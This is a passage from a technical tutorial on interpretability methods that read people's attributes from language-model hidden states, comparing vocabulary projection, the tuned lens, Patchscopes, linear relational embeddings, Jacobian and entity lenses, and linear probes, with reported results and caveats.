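A token drawn uniformly at random matches the candidate set 2.3% of the time. This is too low a baseline for judging a rate of 20 or 30%, because candidate sets contain many ordinary words, and the projection of almost any person's name may produce ordinary words too. GPT-J's published tokens at layer 22 include "National", "Award" and "career" for both Messier and Joe Montana. These words would probably match the candidate sets of most famous athletes and many scientists.

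The chance rate may also change with depth. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the top predictions in early layers. It suggests this is probably because the lens fails to decode those layers, so the largest group of tokens, with tens of thousands of members, fills the list by default. Such a list is close to a random draw, so 2.3% is a reasonable baseline for it. If later lists contain more words that are common in biographies, their chance rate is higher, and the attributes rate could rise from layer to layer without the state gaining any information about the particular subject.

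A better baseline scores the same 50 tokens against the candidate sets of other subjects. With $M$ as a group of such subjects, the corrected rate is

$$D_{\ell}(s) = \frac{|T_k^{\ell}(s) \cap A_s|}{k} - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s' \in M} \frac{|T_k^{\ell}(s) \cap A_{s'}|}{k}$$

This subtracts, separately at each layer, whatever the list would have scored anyway, including from fragments such as "ing" and words such as "career". The sets being compared should be about the same size, because a larger set matches more words. If they aren't, random sampling can reduce the larger sets.

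What the result means depends on who is in $M$. GPT-2 XL's tokens for Messier at layer 40 scored 7 out of 12, or 58%, against his own invented set. A set for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, would probably match none of them, leaving a difference of 58 points. If an invented set for Brett Hull, another hockey player, contained "hockey", "Hockey", "NHL", "retired", "jersey", "Blues" and "Dallas", it would match five of the 12 and leave only 17 points. The comparison with Sukarno shows that the state carries something about Messier or his field. The comparison with Hull tests whether it carries anything more specific, but does so by removing the fact that Messier plays hockey, which may be what the experimenter wanted to find. Both comparisons are therefore worth reporting.

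*The Intrusion Pathway* used this kind of comparison for its MLP updates. It also ran the measure on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose names refer to nobody in particular, and found no comparable enrichment at the names. The same test is a useful check on any version of the attributes rate, because names the model has no information about should score near zero after the correction. If they don't, the problem is in either the candidate sets or the comparison group.

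### What the count leaves out

The attributes rate pools every kind of word, so it can't separate nationality from occupation. A curve of the rate would therefore hide the changes in GPT-J's published tokens for Messier. At layer 13 they include "ice" and "career". At layer 17 "Canadian" and "Canada" appear, along with "hockey" and "NHL". By layer 22 "Canadian" and "Canada" are no longer in the published list, but the words for his sport remain. This doesn't prove that the representation has lost his nationality, since "Canadian" could have dropped a few dozen places in the ranking while its score stayed the same.

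To follow one attribute, it's better to record the rank or score of its own token at every layer. For nationality, that means comparing "Canada" and "Canadian" with the corresponding words for other countries. This doesn't require a Wikipedia set, and comparing only country words excludes competing words such as "Jr" and "career". Shared first tokens are still a problem.

A match also doesn't mean the word is true of the subject. GPT-2 XL's tokens for Sukarno at layer 40 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A Wikipedia paragraph about a state visit would be enough to put "Bangkok" in his candidate set, where it would count as much as "Jakarta".

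Geva and colleagues found something similar when they projected individual vectors from the MLP sublayers. One vector that contributed strongly to the state of Mark Walters, a retired English footballer, projected to "midfielder" and "striker", but also to "touchdowns", "rushing" and "playoffs". It seems to encode ball sports in general, or to combine two kinds of football by mistake. If the reference set were built from English football reports, "midfielder" and "striker" would match and the American words would count as misses, just as stopwords would, so the mistake could not be detected from the rate.

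The count also treats the first and fiftieth tokens equally, even if the first has a far higher score, and leaves out the fifty-first. Extracted attributes had an average rank of 999.5, so the cut-off can also exclude attributes that the model goes on to use. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper about making interpretability methods usable by non-experts, warns more generally that later layers can overwrite a top-ranked token and that information the model relies on may never rank near the top.

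So a low rate is weak evidence that the state lacks a particular fact. A high rate shows that the state encodes the subject's general topic in a form the output head can decode. For a hockey player, encoding the sport is enough to produce most of the matching words.

That may be why the rate is a poor measure of how much a model knows. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, trained models further on text from various academic fields and tested them on a target field. Models trained on closely related fields were consistently better at predicting the target field's technical terms, but the attributes rate did not reliably reflect this. The subjects were technical concepts rather than people, so the result may not carry over to biographies, but it is still a reason not to rank models by the attributes rate.

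### Does the rise come from the layers or from the lens?

The most serious objection is that the attributes rate could rise across layers even if the subject representation gains no attributes. Training fits the output head only to last-layer states, so the head may decode early states badly. The rate would then be low in early layers whatever they contain, and it would rise as the states became more like those in the last layer.

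One source of the mismatch follows from the running sum of layer outputs:

$$x^{L} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(a^k + m^k\right)$$

Projecting $x^{\ell}$ amounts to setting everything in the sum on the right to zero. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out that later layers may add something far from zero on average. The head is trained on states that include this average contribution, which early-layer states lack. The paper found that the resulting bias, a systematic difference between the lens's average predictions and the model's own, was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. It also found that the way hidden states vary drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer, so the head may decode directions from earlier layers incorrectly.

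The size of the problem depends on the model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists BLOOM and the smallest OPT model as cases where the lens can be unreliable, particularly in earlier layers. Comparing a subject's tokens with another subject's candidate set helps only partly, because it cancels out words that the missing average pushes up for every subject but can't recover an attribute that the same error has pushed out of the top 50.

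Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection only approximates what a state encodes, especially in early layers, and that this could in principle account for the rising curve. They think it unlikely to be the whole explanation because the rate is low at the embedding layer and continues to rise in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

The first reason is fairly good for GPT-2 XL. The model uses one matrix for input and output, so projecting an embedding compares tokens with other tokens in the same space. The 4.1% rate for the mean embedding therefore suggests that most of the associated words really are missing at that point. The argument is weaker for GPT-J, which has a separate output matrix. In both models, it applies only to the very start of the curve.

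The second reason is less convincing because the approximation also improves within the last few layers, which alone could raise the rate. Figures from *Darkness Visible* (2026) help to judge by how much. The paper measured how often the top projected token in a twelve-layer model was the correct next token, using both the plain lens and the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer.

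| Layer | Plain lens | With trained correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy rises by 36 points from the first layer to the last with the plain lens and by 30 with the corrected one, so about a sixth of the plain lens's rise is an artefact. This supports Geva and colleagues' view that the overall trend is mostly real. But between layers 9 and 11, the plain lens gains 9.5 points and the corrected one only 4.1, so more than half of the late rise is an artefact. Their second reason applies in these late layers. These figures come from next-token prediction in a small model, not from attribute words in GPT-2 XL, so they show only that the effect can be this large.

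The late rise doesn't occur in every model either. In LLaMA-7B, Fierro and colleagues saw the rate fall over the last seven layers, where the lens should be most accurate. A plausible explanation is that the state at the end of the name is turning into a prediction of the next word, so "was" or a comma displaces "hockey" from the top of the list. In that case, the fall would not reflect a loss of information about hockey.

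The model may write an attribute into the state many layers before the output head can decode it, so the curve of the rate across layers doesn't show when the attribute was added. The difference between the embeddings and the upper layers is therefore more reliable than the shape of the curve between them. Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments avoid part of this problem because they switch off sublayers and measure the rate at one fixed upper layer.

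## Reading attributes through the model's later layers

Vocabulary projection skips the layers that would normally process the subject representation further. Other readouts replace the skipped computation with a trained linear map, the model's own later layers running on another prompt, or a linear approximation of those layers. A readout that includes more of the later computation can recover more attributes, but recovering an attribute this way is weaker evidence that the subject representation already contained it.

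### The tuned lens and its training target

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that makes the layer's states readable by the output head. For layer $\ell$ it trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, together called a translator, and computes

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\delta(A_\ell x + b_\ell))$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers, and $A_\ell$ converts the directions used at layer $\ell$ into those used at the last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, training starts from $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, where the lens is identical to vocabulary projection. It then minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final output $p_i$ and the lens's output at the same position:

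$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_i \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x_i^\ell)\right)\right]$$

Training the lens took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The correction helps most in models where plain projection fails. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top projected token is often the input token in more than half of the layers, so projecting the state at "Davis" may just return "Davis". The lens is fitted to the model's own output instead of true labels, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks.

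A tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, which at the last-subject position is a prediction of the word after the name. Suppose the model gives "was" 30% and a comma 20% after "Miles Davis", and exactly the same probabilities after "Bill Evans", the jazz pianist. The loss is lowest when the lens returns that same distribution for both men. Training therefore doesn't push the translator to preserve the difference between trumpet and piano, and ranking "trumpet" first would raise the loss. A perfectly trained tuned lens would return the model's next-word prediction at every layer, regardless of what else the state held about the person.

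Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this tendency in Anthropic's Claude models. When a prompt required an intermediate step that the model didn't write out, the tuned lens tended to skip to the output instead of showing the step. The tuned lens is useful for measuring how early the model settles on its next word, but a low reading for "trumpet" is weak evidence that the state doesn't represent the instrument.

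The term "tuned lens" doesn't always refer to the same training procedure. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) fits its version by least squares to the last layer's hidden states. This changes the loss, but the last layer's state at the name also serves to predict the next word, so the same objection applies.

### Patchscopes: moving the state into another prompt

A Patchscope keeps the model's later layers but runs them on a prompt written to bring out the attribute. To read an instrument:

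1. Run the model on a text that contains the name, and store the subject representation after layer $\ell$.
2. Write a target prompt that names the relation and ends in a placeholder, such as "The instrument played by x".
3. Run the target prompt, and after layer $\ell^*$ replace the state at "x" with the stored one.
4. Let the model generate up to 20 tokens and check whether "trumpet" is among them.

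The source layer $\ell$ and the target layer $\ell^*$ can differ. If $\ell^*$ is the last layer, no computation remains and the method reduces to vocabulary projection.

The method needs no training and no fixed list of answers, and it can produce whole descriptions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model from 2023, a target prompt with three examples of a name followed by a short description. They patched in the state from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model generated "Country in the United Kingdom", which describes only Wales. With the state from layer 5, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with that from layer 6, it described Diana herself.

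In this experiment, the similarity between the generated descriptions and Wikipedia's rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. The patching method may explain the fall, even if the states lost no information. The researchers patched each state into the layer it came from, so a patch at layer 9 left the placeholder's own states in place in the layers below. Tokens generated later can attend to those states and draw information about "x" instead of Diana.

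Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared how well Patchscopes and a logistic regression probe extract single attributes from GPT-J, using 12 relations and 1,453 examples. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six relations. It correctly identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and a country's currency 51.0% of the time, compared with 17.7%. The probe had higher average accuracy on an athlete's sport (53.8% against 46.3%) and position (75.9% against 72.2%), but these differences were not significant.

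The scoring favoured the Patchscope, which was counted as correct if any target layer produced text containing the answer. This gave it 28 attempts in GPT-J, while the probe had one guess. The probe was also at a disadvantage on chief executives, because the dataset has 287 different people for 298 companies and a classifier can't return a name that was absent from its training examples. These results therefore don't show that the state encodes chief executives in a form that a linear probe misses.

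### What the Patchscope itself contributes

A correct answer from a Patchscope can come from the patched state, the target prompt or the layers that run after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these later layers can add information, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the state stored the attribute. The state may only have identified the subject.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested how much the hidden state is needed. They used six relations from the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues built for their linear maps. In one test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the original text and the question, without patching. In another, they trained T5-Base to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state, then gave Llama the question and only the reconstructed text. The Patchscope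 results are averaged over source layers 1 to 15 and scored leniently, counting success at any target layer.

| Relation | Patchscope | Original text | Reconstructed text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country's currency | 31% | 82% | 44% |
| Food's country of origin | 21% | 58% | 25% |
| Athlete's position | 41% | 59% | 21% |
| Athlete's sport | 73% | 76% | 49% |
| Product's company | 32% | 67% | 39% |
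| Star's constellation | 28% | 43% | 5% |

The original text gave higher accuracy than the Patchscope on every relation. With Ministral 8B, the text averaged 68% and the Patchscope 27%. Latent Interpretation Tuning, which fine-tunes the reading model and gives it the states of all the input's tokens, averaged 64% with Llama, the same as the text alone.

Li and colleagues expected a method with access to the model's internal knowledge to do better than the text. That standard is too strict when the same model produces and reads the state. Given the text, the model computes the same kind of subject representation in its early layers and then processes it as usual, so it has all the information the Patchscope has. The text result shows that these questions can't distinguish a state that holds the currency from one that holds only the country's name, but it doesn't show that the state lacks the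 attribute.

The second possibility is realistic for currencies, foods and products, where the reconstructed text led to at least as many correct answers as the Patchscope. The Patchscope did clearly better for sports, positions and constellations, so those states contain something useful that T5 could not recover as text. This may be a part of the name that the reconstruction got wrong.

A larger reading model makes the problem worse. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that patching states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally improved the descriptions. But when Li and colleagues gave the reading model facts that the target model lacked, it fabricated answers from its own knowledge. A correct fact in a larger model's description may therefore never have been in the target model.

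Two controls help when the same model does both jobs. Patching in other subjects' states shows how often the target prompt produces "trumpet" regardless of the subject. Patching the name's state from layer 0 shows how much the later layers can retrieve from the name's last token before any enrichment. Fixing one target layer in advance also helps. In one experiment, Li and colleagues used source layer 15 and the first target layer, and accuracy on athletes' sports was 22%, compared with 73% in the table. The two figures differ in both source layers and scoring rule, so the lenient rule may explain only part of the gap.

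### Deriving a linear relational embedding

A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces the later layers with one affine map per relation. Hernandez and colleagues derived the map from the model instead of training it on labelled states.

Let $s$ denote the subject representation at a chosen layer, $c$ the surrounding text, and $o$ the last-layer state that the output head uses to predict the answer. In "Miles Davis plays the", $s$ is the state at "Davis" and $o$ is the last-layer state at "the". When the text is fixed, the later layers compute $o$ as a function of $s$, written $o = F(s, c)$.

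The Jacobian of this function is the matrix of its partial derivatives:

$$J_{jk} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial s_k}$$

Each entry gives the rate at which component $j$ of the final state changes when component $k$ of the subject representation changes slightly. For a state $s$ near a known state $s_0$, the first-order Taylor expansion is

$$F(s,c) \approx F(s_0,c) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \left(F(s_0,c) - Js_0\right)$$

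This already has the form of a matrix times $s$ plus a constant. A map derived from Miles Davis alone would fit his neighbourhood best, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over $n = 8$ subjects of the same relation:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F(s_i,c_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

The prompt used to compute each $J_i$ starts with the other seven subjects and their answers as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer in the intended form. The averaging works if the value and slope of the nonlinear part of $F$ both cancel out across subjects.

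The averaged map turned out to be too flat: moving from one subject to another changed its output less than it changed the model's. A one-dimensional case shows how this can happen. The function $\tanh$ rises from −0.76 at −1 to 0.76 at 1, a mean slope of 0.76, but its slope at both of those points is only 0.42. A line built from the local slopes would be too shallow by a factor of 1.8. In GPT-J, the measured factor was about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capital cities. The final map therefore includes a constant $\beta$:

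$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Hernandez and colleagues set $\beta$ once per model, at 2.25 for GPT-J. The LRE's answers matched the model's 43% of the time on average at $\beta = 1$ and 59% at 2.25. At $\beta = 0$, the LRE ignores the subject and returns the same token for every subject, yet it still matched 17% of the time, so an LRE's result needs to be compared with that of a constant guess.

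Replications may use a different formula. Rohweder and colleagues scale only the difference $s - s_i$, so $\beta$ amplifies what distinguishes the subject from the reference subjects. In the original formula, $b$ is not scaled, so a $\beta$ above 1 also amplifies whatever all the subjects share. Rohweder and colleagues also choose $\beta$ separately for each relation.

### Faithfulness and the edit test

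Faithfulness, which served earlier to compare prompts, is the share of new subjects that satisfy

$$\arg\max_t \delta(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t \delta(F(s,c))_t$$

The second score, which Hernandez and colleagues call causality, tests whether the map also shows how to change the model's answer. If $W$ describes the route from subject to answer, inverting it should show what to add to Miles Davis's state to get the answer for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar. With $o'$ as the final state that the model computes for Stevens, the edit is

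$$\tilde{s} = s + W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

The experimenter replaces $s$ with $\tilde{s}$ and lets the model continue. The edit succeeds if the top token becomes "guitar". This happened in GPT-J, which continued the text with "guitar live with his band".

The matrix $W^{\dagger}$ is a low-rank pseudoinverse. An ordinary inverse divides by every singular value of $W$, the factors by which $W$ stretches space along different directions. The smallest singular values are mostly noise, and dividing by them would make that noise dominate the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept only the largest 17 to 243, depending on the relation.

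They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model completed correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. These are some of the results, with the layer that gave the best edits:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Layer (of 28) | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country's capital | 24 | 3 | 88% | 99% |
| Gender suggested by a name | 2 | embedding | 80% | 94% |
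| Athlete's sport | 5 | 6 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 6 | 65% | 87% |
| Person's instrument | 6 | 9 | 59% | 76% |
| Person's occupation | 31 | 8 | 49% | 66% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 6 | 14% | 39% |
| Person's father | 968 | 8 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6 | 6% | 31% |

The result for native language is more impressive than the one for instrument because native language has 30 possible answers instead of six. Rewording the prompt made little difference, with three phrasings of the occupation question giving 41%, 44% and 46%.

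Causality scores are higher than faithfulness scores in nearly every relation, partly because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank that gave the best edits. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations with those settings, and 0.74 with settings chosen for faithfulness. An edit can also succeed with only a roughly correct direction, since it just has to change the state enough to make "guitar" more likely than "trumpet". To estimate an upper limit on success, they replaced Davis's whole state with Stevens's. For the relations they plotted, the LRE edit was nearly as successful as this replacement at each layer. Other causal tests don't depend on a linear map.

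### What a faithful LRE shows about the state

Applying an LRE to the name's embedding, before any layer has run, gave much lower faithfulness in every category of relation. The early layers must therefore add something the map depends on, which is consistent with the account of enrichment. But the LRE for gender worked best on the embedding, and the one for a country's language worked best at layer 1. The token alone may be enough to predict these attributes, as when "Maria" suggests a woman.

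The map also did better than three simpler ones: vocabulary projection, adding a constant vector to the state, and a linear regression trained on the same eight examples. The regression had to estimate a matrix with thousands of rows and columns from eight pairs of vectors, while each Jacobian describes how the model responds to a change in any direction, so eight are enough for a usable average.

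An LRE gives better evidence than a Patchscope that the attribute is already in the state. A nonlinear lookup that responds only to Miles Davis has little effect on slopes measured at eight other musicians, so the averaged map will mostly miss it. If the map still returns "trumpet" for Davis, his state probably shares a direction with other trumpeters' states. For chief executives in GPT-J, a Patchscope scores 47.8% and an LRE scores 6%. We would expect a large gap like this if the company's state identifies the company and nonlinear computation in later layers supplies the name. The Patchscope's easier scoring could also explain some of the gap.

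### The attribute lens

An LRE for one relation can be applied to any hidden state, not only those of the subjects used to evaluate it. Hernandez and colleagues call this the attribute lens. It computes $\delta(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$ for the state $h$ at each layer and position and displays the top token.

For the text "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports showed basketball and the lens for universities showed Princeton, both correct for the former senator. Projecting the same states onto the vocabulary showed only likely next tokens. The maps also work on states from a name alone, even though the examples used to derive them all state the relation.

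The readout that recovered "London" from the Oslo prompts was an attribute lens. A second set of prompts stated a falsehood and then added "Repeat exactly". The true answer was the model's top token in 3% of these prompts and the lens's top token in 63%. It was among their top three tokens in 25% and 78%, respectively.

An attribute lens always returns some token, even for subjects to which the relation doesn't apply. For example, the sports lens has a top token for Angela Merkel. It helps to record that token's probability and compare it with the top token's probability for people who do play a sport.

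### The Jacobian lens: averaging over ordinary text

Each LRE needs a list of subjects and answers for its relation. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues needs neither. It averages Jacobians over 1,000 prompts resembling ordinary training text, and over all pairs of a source position $t$ and an equal or later position $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_{t}^{\ell}}\right]$$

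The readout multiplies a hidden state by this matrix and applies the output head:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\delta(J_\ell\, x))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives vocabulary projection. The lens omits the constant term of the Taylor expansion, so it gives the effect of the state without what the model would output on average anyway.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens can detect a word that the model might use several tokens later. At the end of "Miles Davis", "trumpet" can rank high even if the next token will almost certainly be "was". The lens is therefore better suited to attributes than the tuned lens.

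Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't test the lens on tables of facts about people. Three of their findings limit its use for that purpose.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. But in GPT-J, nearly all of the layers that gave the best LRE edits are in the first third. The lens may therefore miss much of the enrichment, although the two results come from different models.

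The lens also misses information that the model is using. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When the question was which word would come next, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but the lens showed no word for "adjective" at any position. When the question was which part of speech would come next, the lens showed such words at three positions. The text before a person's name might similarly affect whether the lens shows their occupation.

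The lens reads only a small part of a state. For states recorded after prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, a combination of 16 lens directions accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, recalling simple facts doesn't involve this part of the state. Claude still interacted normally when the researchers blocked this part. So the model may still be able to name the instrument even if "trumpet" is missing from the Jacobian lens's output.

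### The entity lens: averaging over similar subjects

Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens to named entities. They compute each Jacobian at a reference entity of the same type as the subject, such as another person, under the neutral prompt "{} is known for". With $s_e$ as the subject's state and $s_i$ and $J_i$ as the state and Jacobian of reference entity $i$, the lens has two versions:

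$$\mathrm{NEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\, s_e \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

The non-contrastive version (NEL) returns whatever the subject's state promotes, including what all people share. The contrastive version (CEL) first subtracts each reference entity's state, which leaves what distinguishes the subject from them. Neither needs $\beta$, because the output head normalizes its input, so scaling the vector doesn't change the ranking.

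The subtraction is risky for nationality and language because it can remove what the references share with the subject. Rohweder and colleagues read the states of 61 French speakers with different reference sets. The contrastive lens gave "French" a median rank of 47 when the references were eight people who don't speak French, but 665 when they were eight French speakers. The non-contrastive lens ranked it 64th and 55th with the same two sets. For 23 people with other native languages, the eight French speakers were the best reference set. No reference set is neutral for every value, so the non-contrastive lens is the safer default.

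Both versions need only the product of a Jacobian and a vector, which two chained backward passes can compute without building the whole matrix. Most libraries use fused attention kernels by default, and these don't support chained backward passes, so the code has to switch to the slower standard implementation of attention.

### Does the entity lens predict which relations are linear?

The entity lens uses no relation prompt and no answers. Rohweder and colleagues asked whether it could still predict which relations have faithful LREs. For each of 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, an open model, they took the median rank that the lens gave the model's own answer. The contrastive lens's score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The non-contrastive lens reached 0.77, but the difference was too small to favour either. The contrastive lens's correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when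 they left out each type of subject in turn.

On the same relations, vocabulary projection had a correlation of 0.21 and the attributes rate had a correlation of −0.40. Because the attributes rate pools all relations, it can't explain why the same people's native languages are easy to decode but their fathers aren't.

The entity lens predicts LRE performance poorly when object cardinality, the number of subjects that share each answer, is very high or very low. LREs do better than the lens predicts when many subjects share an answer, by 29 percentage points for the gender of a name and 24 for a landmark's continent. They do worse than predicted when almost every subject has a different answer, by 38 points for fathers, 30 for mothers and 26 for chief executives. The lens is informative mainly for relations between these extremes, such as occupation.

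The faithfulness figures are also optimistic. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of $\beta$, then chose the best of the 36 combinations using the same subjects on which they report faithfulness. This inflates the scores most for relations with few test subjects, and five of the 28 have fewer than ten. The lens used layer 17 for every relation, but that was also the best layer for the LRE in 15 of the 28, and they didn't test how much the correlation depends on the choice of layer. The correlation might be lower on separate test subjects.

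They interpret the correlation as evidence that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's state already holds, not on the relation. A swapping experiment supports this more directly. They split each LRE into a part that depends on the subject and a constant part, called the anchor, and tested 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The complete map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22, and the anchor alone gave none. Combining the capital anchor with the subject part of the map for largest cities again produced 12 correct capitals. The anchor evidently selects the relation, while the subject part supplies information that both relations use.

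Replacing the subject part with the non-contrastive entity lens, which uses neither relation, gave only seven correct capitals. For 24 athletes, the same replacement gave 21 correct sports, compared with 22 for the complete map and six for the anchor alone. So a neutral prompt captures much of the state's information about a person's sport, but less of its information about a country's capital.

The entity lens is still unreliable for individual facts. Within a single relation, the median correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE was only 0.24, and the correlation was negative for universities and occupations. Some of these failures occur because the model associates the name with somebody else, or because the answer begins with an uninformative token.

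### Which readout to use

| Question about the state at "Miles Davis" | Readout | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the output head already read "trumpet" from it? | Vocabulary projection | Early layers may be unreadable even if they hold the attribute |
| What word is the model about to output after the name? | Tuned lens | A missing attribute means little |
| Can the model work out the instrument from this state, given more layers? | Patchscope | Results for other subjects' states, for layer 0 and for the name as text |
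| Does the state hold the instrument in a linear form shared across musicians? | LRE, or the attribute lens for single cases | A constant guess, the number of possible answers and shared first tokens |
| Which words does the state promote, now or later, in ordinary text? | Jacobian lens | Noise in the first third of the layers |
| Which attributes stand out when no relation is named? | Non-contrastive entity lens | Whether the model associates the name with the right person |
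| What distinguishes him from a chosen group of people? | Contrastive entity lens | Whether the group shares the attribute in question |

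## Training probes for nationality, occupation and other properties

A probe learns from labelled examples to predict one property from the subject representation. The property doesn't have to correspond to a token, so a probe can recover a birth year or a location as well as a country. But a probe may score well by using cues in the names rather than information the model retrieved about the people, and much of the work in a probing experiment goes into checking which it used.

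### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want to read nationality from a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, using 4,000 people from 20 countries.

1. Run each person's prompt once and save the state at the last-subject position after every layer. Each layer gives a matrix $X$ with one row per person.
2. Split the people into training, validation and test sets, for example 2,400, 800 and 800. If the dataset has several prompts or spellings for one person, put them all in the same set. Otherwise the probe can recognise Miles Davis from training and repeat his label.
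3. Standardise each dimension, using the mean and standard deviation of the training set only.
4. Fit the probe on the training set with several penalty strengths $\lambda$, and keep the one that scores best on the validation set.
5. Score the test set once. Anyone who plans to report only the best layer should choose it on the validation set too.

For nationality, the probe is a softmax classifier with a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each country $c$:

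$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot x + b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k \cdot x + b_k)}$$

Training minimises the average error on the correct labels $y_i$ plus a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\sum_{c=1}^{K}\|w_c\|^2$$

The softmax assumes that each person has one nationality. With yes-or-no labels, each country gets its own classifier, $p_c = 1/(1+e^{-(w_c\cdot x+b_c)})$.

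Ridge regression does the same job for numbers. With the columns of $X$ and $Y$ centred on zero, where $Y$ holds birth years or pairs of coordinates, the weights are

$$\hat{W} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

The usual scores are balanced accuracy for classes and $R^2$ for numbers:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\text{correct}_c}{n_c} \qquad\qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

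Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each country, so a probe that always answers "American" scores 5% with 20 countries, however many of the subjects are American. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average value. $R^2$ can be negative on test data.

### Why the probe needs a penalty

With 2,400 people in the training set and 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so training accuracy is not evidence that the representation carries an attribute.

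Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the penalty helps in regression. Along each principal component of the states (the uncorrelated directions that statisticians use to describe how data vary), the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between the state's coordinate on that component and the property, and $\sigma^2$ is the coordinate's variance. Without a penalty, the denominator is tiny for a component that hardly varies, so a small chance covariance produces a large weight. The penalty adds $\lambda/n$ to the denominator, which keeps it from falling below that value.

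Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people, reading the last token of the name at layer 8. Their errors correspond to an $R^2$ of 0.93 without a penalty and 0.75 with a strong one. But they fitted and scored the probes on the same people, because they wanted to steer the model, not make predictions. An unpenalised regression with 4,096 weights would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.51 on 8,000 people even if the target were pure noise. So the 0.93 doesn't measure how well birth year can be decoded for new people.

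### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested their probes on entities not used to fit them. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama-2 models, saved the hidden state at the last token of each, and fitted ridge probes to predict coordinates or dates. They chose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set, which predicts each entity's coordinates or date using a probe fitted on all the others.

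They also tried a nonlinear probe, an MLP with 256 hidden neurons, of the form $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$. The table gives test $R^2$ at 60% of the models' depth.

| Dataset | Entities | 7B linear | 7B MLP | 70B linear | 70B MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
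| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
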